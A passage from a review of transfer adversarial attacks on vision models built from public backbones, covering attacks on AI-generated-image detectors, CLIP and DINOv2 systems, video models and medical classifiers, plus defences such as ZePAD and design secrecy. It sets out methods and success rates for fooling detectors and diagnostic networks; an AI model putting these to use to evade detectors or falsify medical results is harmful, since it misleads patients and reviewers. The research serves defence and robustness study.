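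The paper doesn't report the targets' accuracy on clean images, so readers can't make this correction. An appendix gives the average transfer rate for each backbone and dataset:

| Backbones | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretrained by colouring photographs | 88–90% | 98–99% | 25–27% | 50% |
| The other 16 | 48–63% | 64–85% | 25–50% | 44–50% |

The highest rates are close to the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten equally common classes and 99% with 100. The attacks may have reduced working classifiers to guessing, or the classifiers may already have been poor. The flower results raise the same doubt, because three of the five colouring backbones (two AlexNets and a ResNet-50) have exactly the same average, 24.91%. That would be a strange coincidence if the attacks were exploiting what each network had learnt.

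The rates of 48% to 63% on CIFAR-10 for the other backbones are substantial, but the table gives no white-box rates for comparison. It also doesn't separate frozen from fully fine-tuned targets, so the charts are the only evidence for the claim that the backbone attack works well regardless of tuning mode.

### Tests with a clearer baseline

The earlier *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes two attacks that don't use the head and compares them with simple baselines. In the first, the attacker knows the target's dataset and has a surrogate trained on it, but ignores the surrogate's head. They average the features of each class and use an image's distance to each average in place of the head's scores. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack lowered a separately trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for ordinary PGD with the head. On two other architectures, the results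 of this attack and PGD were also within four percentage points of each other. The head therefore added little for an attacker who had good features and knew the classes.

The second attack is closer to Arakelyan and colleagues' setting, because the attacker doesn't know the target's classes or even how many there are. The attacker keeps the public ImageNet network's original head, picks one of the classes this network ranks highly for the image, and uses PGD to push the image towards that class. The target was a frozen ImageNet ResNet with a new head for CIFAR-10 (the paper gives both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 as the backbone). With a budget of 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised the target's error from 22.1% to 66.2%.

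Random noise of the same size raised the error to 44.4%, so half of the increase would have happened without knowledge of the backbone. The remaining 22 points are a better measure of how much knowing the backbone helped the attack in this test. The researchers had enlarged CIFAR-10's tiny images to fit the network, which may have made the classifier unusually sensitive to noise. Arakelyan and colleagues report no comparison with random noise.

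The *Headless Horseman* result seems to conflict with Wang, Yao and colleagues' finding that attacks on a public network's own labels almost never fooled models built from it. The size of the changes to the image probably explains much of the difference. Their attack made the smallest change it could, while *Headless Horseman* uses the whole perturbation budget to push the features towards another class.

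Rezaei and Liu's target-agnostic attack (2019) also needs only the public backbone. Their attacker makes inputs that strongly activate one feature at a time, expecting some class in the unknown head to rely heavily on that feature.

The most direct test of the backbone attack is in *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors have frozen backbones and two-layer heads, and the attack budget is 8/255. The paper counts only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack, which removes the problem with the earlier success rate. The backbones are CLIP and DINOv2, both widely used general-purpose networks, and the Swin transformer.

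| Detector's backbone | White-box PGD | Backbone attack | Backbone and a linear layer trained by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Swin | 100% | 51% | 84% |
| DINOv2 | 62% | 28% | 49% |

An attacker who knew only the exact backbone reached about half the white-box success rate. The damage looks worse when measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The backbone attack lowered the CLIP detector's AUC from 0.88 to 0.54 and the Swin detector's from 0.79 to 0.47, so neither could still tell real from fake. The white-box attack lowered both to 0, meaning the detectors scored every fake below every real image.

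A detector classifies images as either real or fake, so its head has one boundary. Scrambling the features moves only some images across it. To move every image across, the attacker has to know roughly where the boundary is. A substitute for the missing head can approximate it, as the last column of the table shows. Musso and colleagues trained a linear layer on real and fake images and attacked its output instead of the raw features, which raised the success rate by 21 to 33 points. A more complex substitute, which also uses CLIP's text features, reached 100%, 99% and 56%. In these tests the attacker trained on the same images as the detector, so part of the gain may come from knowledge of the data.

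### CLIP, vision transformers and other tasks

Musso and colleagues attacked only classifiers, but developers also use public backbones in systems that write captions, outline objects or estimate distances. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), Silva, Becattini and Seidenari attacked several such systems through their backbones without using any labels.

Their attack has two parts. One moves the image's features away from their original values, as in the backbone attack, but measures straight-line distance instead of the angle. The other disturbs *attention*, which sets how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch in a transformer. For each patch, the attack multiplies each original attention weight by its new value, adds up the products and minimizes the total. Suppose a patch gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three others. If the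 weights stay the same, the total is 0.54. If they change to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total falls to 0.18, and the patch now draws mainly on the one that originally had the least weight.

The table compares this attack with attacks designed for the particular task. The budget was 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for the rest.

| Task and backbone | Measure | No attack | Attack through the backbone | Attack designed for the task |
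|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | Attack success rate | – | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Captions, CLIP ViT-L | CIDEr, similarity to human captions (higher is better) | 1.29 | 0.07 | – |
| Outlining objects, DINOv2 | Overlap with the correct outlines (1 is perfect) | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Estimating depth, DINOv2 | Error (lower is better) | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

For classification, attacking the backbone was nearly as effective as using the labels. For outlining objects, it was at least as effective as the specialised attack, but it was clearly weaker for estimating depth. In classification, moving the features alone succeeded 97.9% of the time, and disturbing attention alone succeeded 86.4%. Disturbing attention mattered more for outlining objects and estimating depth, probably because those tasks depend on where things are in the picture.

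The 98.4% is much higher than the backbone attack's 50% on fake-image detectors, even with a smaller budget. This may be because a classifier with 1,000 similar classes has boundaries close by in many directions, so almost any large change in the features produces a wrong label. Tasks with few, well-separated answers should be harder to disrupt. Neither study varied only the number of classes, so this explanation is a guess.

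In tests by Silva and colleagues, attacks succeeded far less often when the target had a different backbone. They altered images using CLIP with a vision transformer, then tested whether models could still find the right caption for each image. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against the same CLIP model, but only 6.4% of the time against a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-101. Against two other models that match images with text, it succeeded 2.4% (ALBEF) and 5.5% (TCL) of the time. An attack that also altered the captions did somewhat better, succeeding 11.2% of the time against the ResNet version of CLIP.

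Attacks designed for transfer do better between transformers and convolutional networks, as in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, though with a larger budget. The low rates here show that this type of attack depends heavily on having exactly the right network, since knowing that the target uses "CLIP" wasn't enough.

### Video models and partly tuned backbones

Lu and colleagues tested four systems that find actions in long videos, all built on VideoMAE, a public video backbone. Three keep the backbone frozen. The fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it, but seems to do so through a limited number of parameters instead of retraining every weight. The attacker had the original VideoMAE and could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

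The table gives *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a system names the right action at the right time. The plain attack pushes the features of each frame away from their original values. The stronger attack also makes the features of neighbouring frames inconsistent, compares each frame with the others and uses an earlier method for improving transfer.

| System | Backbone | No attack | Plain feature attack | Stronger attack |
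|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.9 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| DyFADet | Frozen | 49.9 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.2 | 21.1 | 3.1 |

Under the plain attack, AdaTAD kept 40% of its original score, while the frozen systems kept 14% to 17%. Under the stronger attack, it kept only 6%. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, of people's everyday activities at home, where AdaTAD's score fell from 36.1 to 10.1 under the plain attack and to 5.7 under the stronger one. Fine-tuning therefore protected AdaTAD much better against the plain attack than against the stronger one. AdaTAD differs from the other three systems in design, so some of its resistance may have other causes.

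This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the backbone's weights doesn't necessarily protect a model from these attacks. It is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning at a high learning rate, which can make a network differ much more from its public version. For example, Wang, Yao and colleagues' fully retrained flower classifier resisted most attacks made with the matching backbone.

The effect was also smaller when the backbone fed a large language model that answers questions about a video. Lu and colleagues attacked VideoLLaVA through its public video encoder on 20 types of question. On average, their attack changed 42% of the correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 30% for the best older attack. The rate ranged from 20% for questions about changes in an object's state to 79% for questions about fine-grained actions. The rates may have been lower because the language model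 can sometimes answer from the wording of the question or from the parts of the video that survive the attack.

### Defending a public backbone

A developer can make these attacks harder by adversarially training the backbone before using it, but this can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier defence, Gen-AF, which raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%.

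Their own defence, ZePAD, tries to avoid this trade-off by using three backbones instead of one. Two are public backbones, pretrained with different self-supervised methods, which the developer then trains on adversarial examples. An attacker who knows one of them must also fool the other. The third is a new backbone that the developer trains on their own clean images. Each backbone has its own head, and ZePAD weights the three predictions by their confidence.

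If a head's highest class probability is $m_i$, its confidence score $c_i$ and its share of the decision $W_i$ are

$$c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}, \qquad W_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}$$

Suppose the three heads' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their confidence scores are about 2.99, 0.50 and 0.30, so the first head gets 79% of the weight, although its probability is less than twice the second head's. Lei and colleagues found that the backbone trained on clean images tended to be most confident on ordinary images, and the other two on adversarial ones. The weighting therefore tends to favour the backbone best suited to each image, without anyone labelling the image as clean or altered.

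ZePAD was tested against AdvEncoder, an attack that aims to disrupt a public backbone whatever the later task is. The attack's perturbation budget was 10/255. The attacker knew how the public backbone had been pretrained and on what data, but didn't have the defended version. The table shows average accuracy over 11 ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

| Task | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, ZePAD | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, ZePAD |
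|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 93.2% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| STL-10 | 63.7% | 80.6% | 36.0% | 71.0% |
| Traffic signs | 70.1% | 94.3% | 14.2% | 70.1% |
| House numbers | 65.2% | 94.4% | 12.8% | 85.8% |

The defended models were at least as accurate under attack as the undefended ones were on clean images. But the large gains on clean images probably come more from the third backbone, which was trained on the task's own images, than from the defence. When both the public backbones' pretraining data and the task were CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed (93.3% without the defence and 93.6% with it). In another test, on animal photographs, removing the third backbone lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.0%.

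The same test suggests that mixing backbones helps even without adversarial training. Under attack, the undefended model classified 35.5% of images correctly, three backbones without adversarial training classified 59.4% correctly, and the full defence classified 74.7% correctly. An attacker who knows only the public backbone has no direct way to disturb the features of a private one, so the gain from mixing comes partly from no longer depending on the public network alone.

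Lei and colleagues also want developers to be able to train the defence once and reuse it for other tasks, but this works less well than training it for each task. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on house numbers under attack was 87.0% after adversarial training on house numbers, 59.5% after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 13.1% with no defence.

ZePAD is also demanding for the developers who rely most on public backbones. It runs three networks on every image, and the developer has to train one of them on their own data. A team with only a few hundred photographs may not be able to train that network well.

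## ImageNet pretraining and transfer in medical imaging

Full fine-tuning can weaken attacks on a public backbone, but an attacker can start from the same public weights and fine-tune a surrogate on similar images. ImageNet pretraining is common in medical imaging, although scans look little like ImageNet photographs. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) compares pretrained medical imaging networks with ones that started from random weights to measure how much the shared starting point helps the attacker.

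They argue that some people already inside the healthcare system would have a motive to attack. A clinic could alter scans to justify treatments it gets paid for, and a company could make a drug trial look more successful.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers used three public image collections. The first has 88,702 photographs of the retina, in which the networks had to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral. The second has 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding. The third has 327,680 small patches of lymph-node tissue, in which the networks had to detect cancer that had spread there.

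For each collection, the researchers trained four versions each of Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Two versions of each architecture started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, so every target could be attacked using a separately trained surrogate of either kind. The researchers apparently used full fine-tuning for the ImageNet versions.

The attacker made untargeted adversarial examples on the surrogate, with FGSM or 20 steps of PGD, and couldn't query the target. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on pixel values from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 grey levels, less than a sixth of the 16/255 common in ImageNet transfer tests. The researchers chose the largest budget that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image when they compared images side by side, though they could already see the changes on X-rays. They say a blinded test with medical experts would be better.

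They report the AUC rather than an attack success rate. For the eye images, the AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. If three diseased eyes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy eyes score 0.6 and 0.1, the diseased eye scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An attack lowers the scores of diseased eyes and raises those of healthy ones, so it can push the AUC below 0.5, the level of random guessing, and even to 0, where every healthy eye scores higher than every diseased one.

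At an AUC of 0, the system misdiagnoses all the healthy eyes, all the diseased eyes, or both, whatever the cut-off. Some diagnoses can still be right. If every score is below the cut-off, for example, the system classifies all the healthy eyes correctly but misses all the diseased ones.

### Results with and without pretraining

In the table, the surrogate and target were trained on the same images. Each value is an average over both attacks and both architectures, and a lower AUC means the attacks transferred better.

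| Architectures | Target started from | Surrogate started from | Eyes | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
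| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Pretraining made the biggest difference for eye images. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture and both started from ImageNet weights, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, the lowest value even a white-box attack could reach. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 when neither network was pretrained, and from 0.94 to 0.80 when only the target was. The pretrained eye networks were therefore vulnerable mainly to surrogates that also started from ImageNet weights.

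Two pretrained networks with the same architecture start with identical weights, which could be enough to keep them alike. But Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have different architectures and can't share weights, and the pretrained pair still fell to 0.24, compared with 0.55 for the randomly initialised pair. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that identical weights are probably not the only cause. Pretrained networks may also keep features they learnt from ImageNet, which would bring their decision boundaries closer together.

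The X-ray results show the same pattern less clearly. With the same architecture, the AUC fell to 0.31 for the pretrained pair and 0.48 for the random pair. With different architectures, the AUC of pretrained targets fell to 0.59 even when the surrogate had started from random weights, lower than the 0.64 for two random networks. Pretrained X-ray networks may simply be easier to fool, whatever the surrogate. A white-box attack on each target would help settle this, but the researchers report none.

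For lymph nodes, the effect was reversed. With the same architecture, the random pair fell to 0.41 and the pretrained pair only to 0.61.

The researchers link these differences to how useful pretraining was. On unaltered images, it raised the AUC by 0.08 for eyes and 0.03 for X-rays, but not at all for lymph nodes. They suggest that a network that benefits more from ImageNet also keeps more of what it learnt there. This is plausible, but it rests on three datasets that also differ in other ways. The lymph-node networks learnt from 147,456 images, against about 39,000 for eyes and 44,000 for X-rays, so they had more opportunity to move away from their starting weights. That might explain why pretraining didn't raise their AUC, but not why it seemed to protect them.

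### Checking for ordinary noise

To find out how much of the damage came from ordinary noise, Bortsova and colleagues moved each perturbation's values to random positions in the image. The shuffled version changes pixels by the same amounts but no longer follows the surrogate's gradient. At the budget of 0.02, it lowered the AUC by 0.01 for eyes and had no measurable effect on the other two. The original perturbations lowered the AUC by about 0.2 to 0.4.

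Random noise explains much less of this result than it did in *Headless Horseman*, where it accounted for half of the extra errors. Noise mattered more here when the perturbations were larger. With FGSM at 0.06, shuffled perturbations lowered the AUC for eyes from 0.86 to 0.73.

All the networks in this test started from random weights, so it doesn't directly show how pretrained networks respond to noise. In the main results for eye images, however, pretrained targets kept an AUC of 0.86 under perturbations of the same budget crafted on a randomly initialized network with a different architecture. General sensitivity to small changes therefore can't explain the fall to 0.00.

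### Different training images

Those attackers had the target's own training images. In another experiment, the researchers split each collection into halves by patient. They trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half or part of the other half. All the networks started from random weights.

| Architectures | Surrogate's training images | Eyes | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
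|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Target's own half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Target's own half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In most cases, the attack was weaker without the target's images, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection. For X-rays and lymph node images, the difference was much smaller when the architectures also differed.

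Bortsova and colleagues state that training the surrogate on different images from the target's protected both architectures, but their supplement shows an exception for eye images. When they attacked DenseNet-121 with another DenseNet-121, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.45 whichever half of the data the surrogate had learnt from. PGD lowered it to 0.53 with the target's own half and 0.51 with the other. All of the protection in the average came from Inception-v3, where the AUC under FGSM was 0.29 with the same images and 0.54 with different ones. Halving the surrogate's data did protect the DenseNet, whose AUC stayed at 0.76, so for that network the amount of data the attacker had mattered more than whether the target had trained on it too.

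A hospital with private images usually has far fewer. To simulate this, the researchers trained the targets on a tenth of the first half of the data, which left about 3,900 eye images, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 lymph-node patches. They trained the surrogates on all of the other half.

| Architectures | Both networks started from | Eyes | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
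| No attack | Random | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Same | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Attacks hardly worked on the randomly initialized networks. For eye images, this is weak evidence of robustness, because the AUC before the attack was only 0.61, which is not much better than guessing and left little room for it to fall. The lymph-node networks are better evidence, since their AUC without pretraining started at 0.81 and fell only to 0.78.

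Pretrained networks for eye images were still very vulnerable, even though the attacker had none of their training images. In the supplement, PGD lowered a pretrained DenseNet-121's performance from 0.87 to 0.01 when the surrogate had the same architecture. Developers with few images depend most on pretraining, which in this case also gave the attacker most of what they needed.

However, the "private" images came from the same public collection as the attacker's, so both sets had similar photographs and the same labelling style. A real hospital's images could differ more.

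### Attacks built from ordinary photographs

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, studied an attacker who had no medical images but did have the target's final weights, which makes the attack white-box with respect to the model. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to build one universal perturbation for each network, then added it to medical images.

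The targets were networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to classify images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and cross-sectional scans of the retina. For comparison, the researchers also trained Inception-v3 from random weights. Perturbation size, as a percentage of the average size of an image, was 4% for skin and X-rays and 8% for retinal scans on the pretrained networks, and double that on the networks trained from random weights. The table gives the share of images whose label predicted by Inception-v3 changed.

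| Network started from | Perturbation built from | Skin | Retinal scans | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet photographs | about 80% | 40–60% | about 50% |
| Random, double budget | ImageNet photographs | 50% | 75% | 22% |
| Random, double budget | Medical training images | 93% | 75% | 46% |
| Random, double budget | Random noise | 7% | 10% | 0.4% |

The 50% for X-rays is close to the most this perturbation could achieve, because it pushed nearly every image towards "normal" and half of the test images were already normal.

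Without pretraining, the skin and X-ray networks became harder to fool with perturbations built from photographs, even at twice the size. Against the retinal network, these perturbations worked as well as ones built from medical images. The X-ray network also became harder to fool with perturbations built from medical images, which had fooled the pretrained version almost every time at half the size, so the loss of ImageNet features doesn't fully explain its resistance.

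Targeted attacks made from photographs could also work. One perturbation made the pretrained Inception-v3 label 97% of skin images as melanoma, against 15% for random noise. The same method reached only 10.5% on VGG-16, about the same as noise. Minagi and colleagues show that keeping medical images private doesn't protect a pretrained network if its weights are public. They point out that some medical networks are open source, and that hospitals may share trained models to avoid sharing patient data.

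### Later studies of medical transfer

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the controlled comparison, possibly in part because researchers rarely train the randomly initialized networks it needs. According to *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, most studies of adversarial attacks on medical images use pretrained models. Several newer studies measure transfer between pretrained models but can't show what pretraining contributed.

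Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, cite the earlier comparison and come closest to following it up. They made adversarial X-rays using a ResNet-50 trained to detect COVID-19 and tested them on an EfficientNet-B0. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, the EfficientNet still classified 95.0% correctly under PGD and 79.2% under FGSM. At 0.05, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

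Something seems to have gone wrong with the attacks. PGD at 0.05 left the ResNet-50 itself with 84.7% accuracy, while the less powerful FGSM left it with 68.4%. Bortsova and colleagues say studies should check that an iterated attack beats a one-step attack when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The PGD images also did far more damage to the EfficientNet than to the ResNet-50 they were made on. Random noise might have had a similar effect on the EfficientNet, but Akhtom and colleagues didn't test this.

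In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four pretrained architectures against one another. Their attack alters only the diseased part of an image and suppresses the features that most affect the surrogate's output. On two-class tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time on average for eye images but only 37% for skin images. The high rate for eyes fits the earlier result, but the study included no randomly initialized networks for comparison. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

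The highest rates, which are also the least informative, come from *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026). It reports that attacks between convolutional networks succeeded 53% to 95% of the time on four medical collections, but it used ImageNet networks without fine-tuning them on any medical images. A network that has never learnt the medical labels will get most images wrong without an attack, so these rates are weak evidence about a working diagnostic system.

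Transfer can also fail when the attacker has the target's data. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, an attacker with the target's malaria images reduced a MobileNetV3 surrogate to 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03. The target, a small Swin transformer, still classified 82% of the images correctly at a budget of 0.1.

### What it costs to avoid standard components

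Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider random starting weights and custom architectures, and to rely less on public training data. The advice is for systems whose users have a reason to manipulate the results and a chance to alter the images unnoticed. They recommend these measures only alongside explicit defences, and only if the measures don't significantly reduce performance or slow development.

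That last condition rules out many systems. Giving up pretraining lowered the AUC on eye images from 0.94 to 0.86 with the larger training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the smaller one. In Minagi and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2%, even with six times as many passes through the training data, but made almost no difference for retinal scans and X-rays. Other studies also differ on whether pretraining helps. *Construction and Validation of a General Medical Image Dataset for Pretraining* found pretrained networks much better on small medical collections, and *Improving Deep Learning Based Lung Nodule Classification Through Optimized Adaptive Intensity Correction* found them more accurate at classifying lung growths. But *MetaChest* cites studies of specialised images in which ImageNet weights gave no improvement over random ones.

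The protection from random weights and the loss of accuracy seem to go together. The eye networks gained the most protection and also lost the most accuracy. For lymph nodes, giving up pretraining did not reduce accuracy, but it made the attack more effective with the larger training set and a matching surrogate.

Avoiding pretraining also protects a target less than it first appears, because an attacker can train a surrogate without pretraining too. On eye images, adversarial examples from a randomly initialized surrogate with the same architecture and data lowered a randomly initialized target's AUC to 0.44. This is much better than 0.00 but still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

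Changing the architecture has less of a downside if another one is equally accurate. Switching raised the pretrained networks' AUC under attack from 0.00 to 0.24 for eye images, from 0.31 to 0.50 for X-rays and from 0.61 to 0.75 for lymph node images. However, the researchers only switched between two popular networks and didn't test a custom design, which could be less similar to the attacker's surrogate but might also be less accurate.

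Developers could instead keep pretraining and change the images. In *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, Chen and Luo (2024) attribute some of the vulnerability to the difference between natural and medical images. Their method adds colour to medical images and adapts their texture to make them more like natural ones, and they report that this made attacks less effective.

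Minagi and colleagues suggest pretraining on medical images instead, but didn't test it. This removes the link to ImageNet, but a public medical network can become a shared weakness in the same way. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one faint noise pattern to disrupt the features of UNI2-h, a public backbone for tissue images. They tested it on new images against seven public backbones, each frozen and with a linear classifier on top.

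The pattern lowered accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.3% and also transferred to the six other backbones. With Virchow2, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5%, and with Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models. While building the pattern, the researchers randomly masked parts of the images and dropped some attention connections. Without these steps, the attack was stronger on UNI2-h but weaker on the other backbones.

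For chest X-rays, *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tested four specialised medical backbones and found that none was robust to black-box attacks by default. It concludes that developers have to measure robustness directly rather than infer it from the pretraining or the architecture.

### Keeping the design secret

Bortsova and colleagues also recommend withholding the architecture, the starting weights and identifying details of the training data. This could help because, in their results, an attacker who wrongly assumed a pretrained eye network had started from random weights would leave its AUC at 0.80, while one who guessed correctly would reduce it to 0.00.

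But pretraining is the usual choice, so an attacker would probably guess it. They could also attack several surrogates at once, some pretrained and some not. If the system accepts enough queries, fingerprinting may identify the backbone. A wrong guess about pretraining also hinders the attack less on some images than on others. On X-rays, attacks made with the wrong guess still reduced the target's AUC to 0.55, little better than chance, when the architectures matched.

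Secrecy protects even less against insiders, the attackers who worry the researchers most. Someone at a hospital or supplier may already know the network's design or have access to the same images. If the details leak, the developer has to replace the network to regain the protection.

Secrecy can still make an attack from outside harder, particularly when the target's architecture and training images both differ from the attacker's. But it also makes a medical system harder for others to examine. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers not to hide how they evaluated a system or which data they used to evaluate it. Others need that information to check that the system is safe and works as well as it should.

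## Mismatched data, architecture and class balance

Bortsova and colleagues varied the architecture, the starting weights and the training images, but they trained each surrogate on images from the same public collection as its target. An outsider attacking a private model may be wrong about several things at once. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. When they tried to test models that large technology companies offer online, they didn't know which images to train a surrogate on, how many of each class to include or which architecture to use.

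They built a scheme for testing transfer around these three unknowns, called DUMB (dataset sources, model architecture and balance). It hasn't become a standard. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the field still had no agreed framework for evaluating transfer attacks.

### The eight cases

Each of the three properties either matches between surrogate and target or doesn't, which gives eight cases.

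| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | The attacker has inside information, or both sides made the standard choices |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | The developer rebalanced a standard dataset |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | Several architectures do the task about equally well |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | The developer rebalanced the data and chose another architecture |
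| C5 | Different | Same | Same | Both sides collected their own images for a naturally balanced task |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | Both sides collected their own images, with different proportions |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | Only the proportions happen to agree |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | The attacker guessed everything wrong |

Except in the white-box case, an attacker doesn't know in advance which row applies.

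Alecci and colleagues chose three two-class tasks, which were telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, about 14,000 per set. They deleted duplicates, removed unsuitable pictures by hand and kept 10,000 per set, 7,000 of them for training. They then made less balanced versions of each training set by discarding images of bikes, cats or men until that class made up 40%, 30% or 20% of the images. At 20%, the cats and dogs training set has 875 cats and 3,500 dogs. They kept the test images evenly split between the two classes.

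The researchers trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on every version, for a total of 72 models, or 24 per task. Seven of their 13 attacks compute a change for a particular surrogate: FGSM, four of its variants (PGD, BIM, RFGSM and the translation-invariant TIFGSM), DeepFool and the Square attack. The other six are simple image edits, such as blurring.

Within each task, each of the 24 models served as a surrogate against all 24, including itself. This gave 576 pairs per task and 12,096 tests for the seven computed attacks. The edits need no surrogate, so they added only 864 tests, for a total of 12,960. Because there is only one model for each combination of source, architecture and balance, C1 pairs each model with itself and is a white-box attack. The other seven cases test transfer.

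### Shared starting weights

All 72 models very probably started from ImageNet weights, although Alecci and colleagues don't name the weights. They describe the training as fine-tuning and say they followed PyTorch's official documentation. PyTorch's *transfer learning tutorial*, which uses ants and bees as its example, loads ImageNet weights for fine-tuning. The models' F1 scores also suggest ImageNet weights. F1 combines a model's false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect model scores 1. AlexNet scored at least 0.93 on cats and dogs even with 875 cats to learn from, which would be hard to do from random weights.

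If so, two models with the same architecture also began with the same weights. The "architecture" column of the scheme then describes the whole public backbone, and the tests can't separate the effect of the layer layout from that of the starting weights. The researchers also don't say whether they froze any layers.

### How far the attacks could change an image

For each attack, Alecci and colleagues picked the perturbation strength that fooled the surrogate most often while keeping the average SSIM between the altered images and the originals at 0.4 or above. SSIM measures image similarity and is 1 for identical images. For the attacks with a per-pixel budget, they tried values of ε up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly five times the usual 16/255.

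Changes of that size are easy to see, so these settings favour the attacker, and a low success rate under them is stronger evidence against the attack than it would be at 8/255. However, an attack like BIM may already fool its own surrogate every time at a small ε, in which case tuning on the surrogate gives no reason to increase ε. That ε may be too small to fool any other model, so the choice of attack strength could explain part of the difference between attacks.

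### Architecture matters most

Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture (C1, C2, C5 and C6). Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed. They chart the rates for each case but give few figures in the text. For men and women, they put the best attack's success rate close to 100% in four of the eight cases, presumably the four with matching architectures. Two of these four have different data sources and two have different class balances, so neither mismatch can have lowered the success rate much there.

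The result agrees with the medical tests on eye images and X-rays, where changing the architecture also weakened attacks between pretrained networks, but by much less. Musso et al. and Silva et al. likewise found that attacks through a backbone depend on the attacker having the right one.

TIFGSM was the best attack in most cases, but it was the only one of the seven designed to transfer, so the results show little about how it would compare with other transfer attacks. Newer methods did much better in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The DUMB tests therefore show only that a set of mostly older, simpler attacks failed across architectures. With a feature-level attack, the gap between matching and different architectures might be much smaller.

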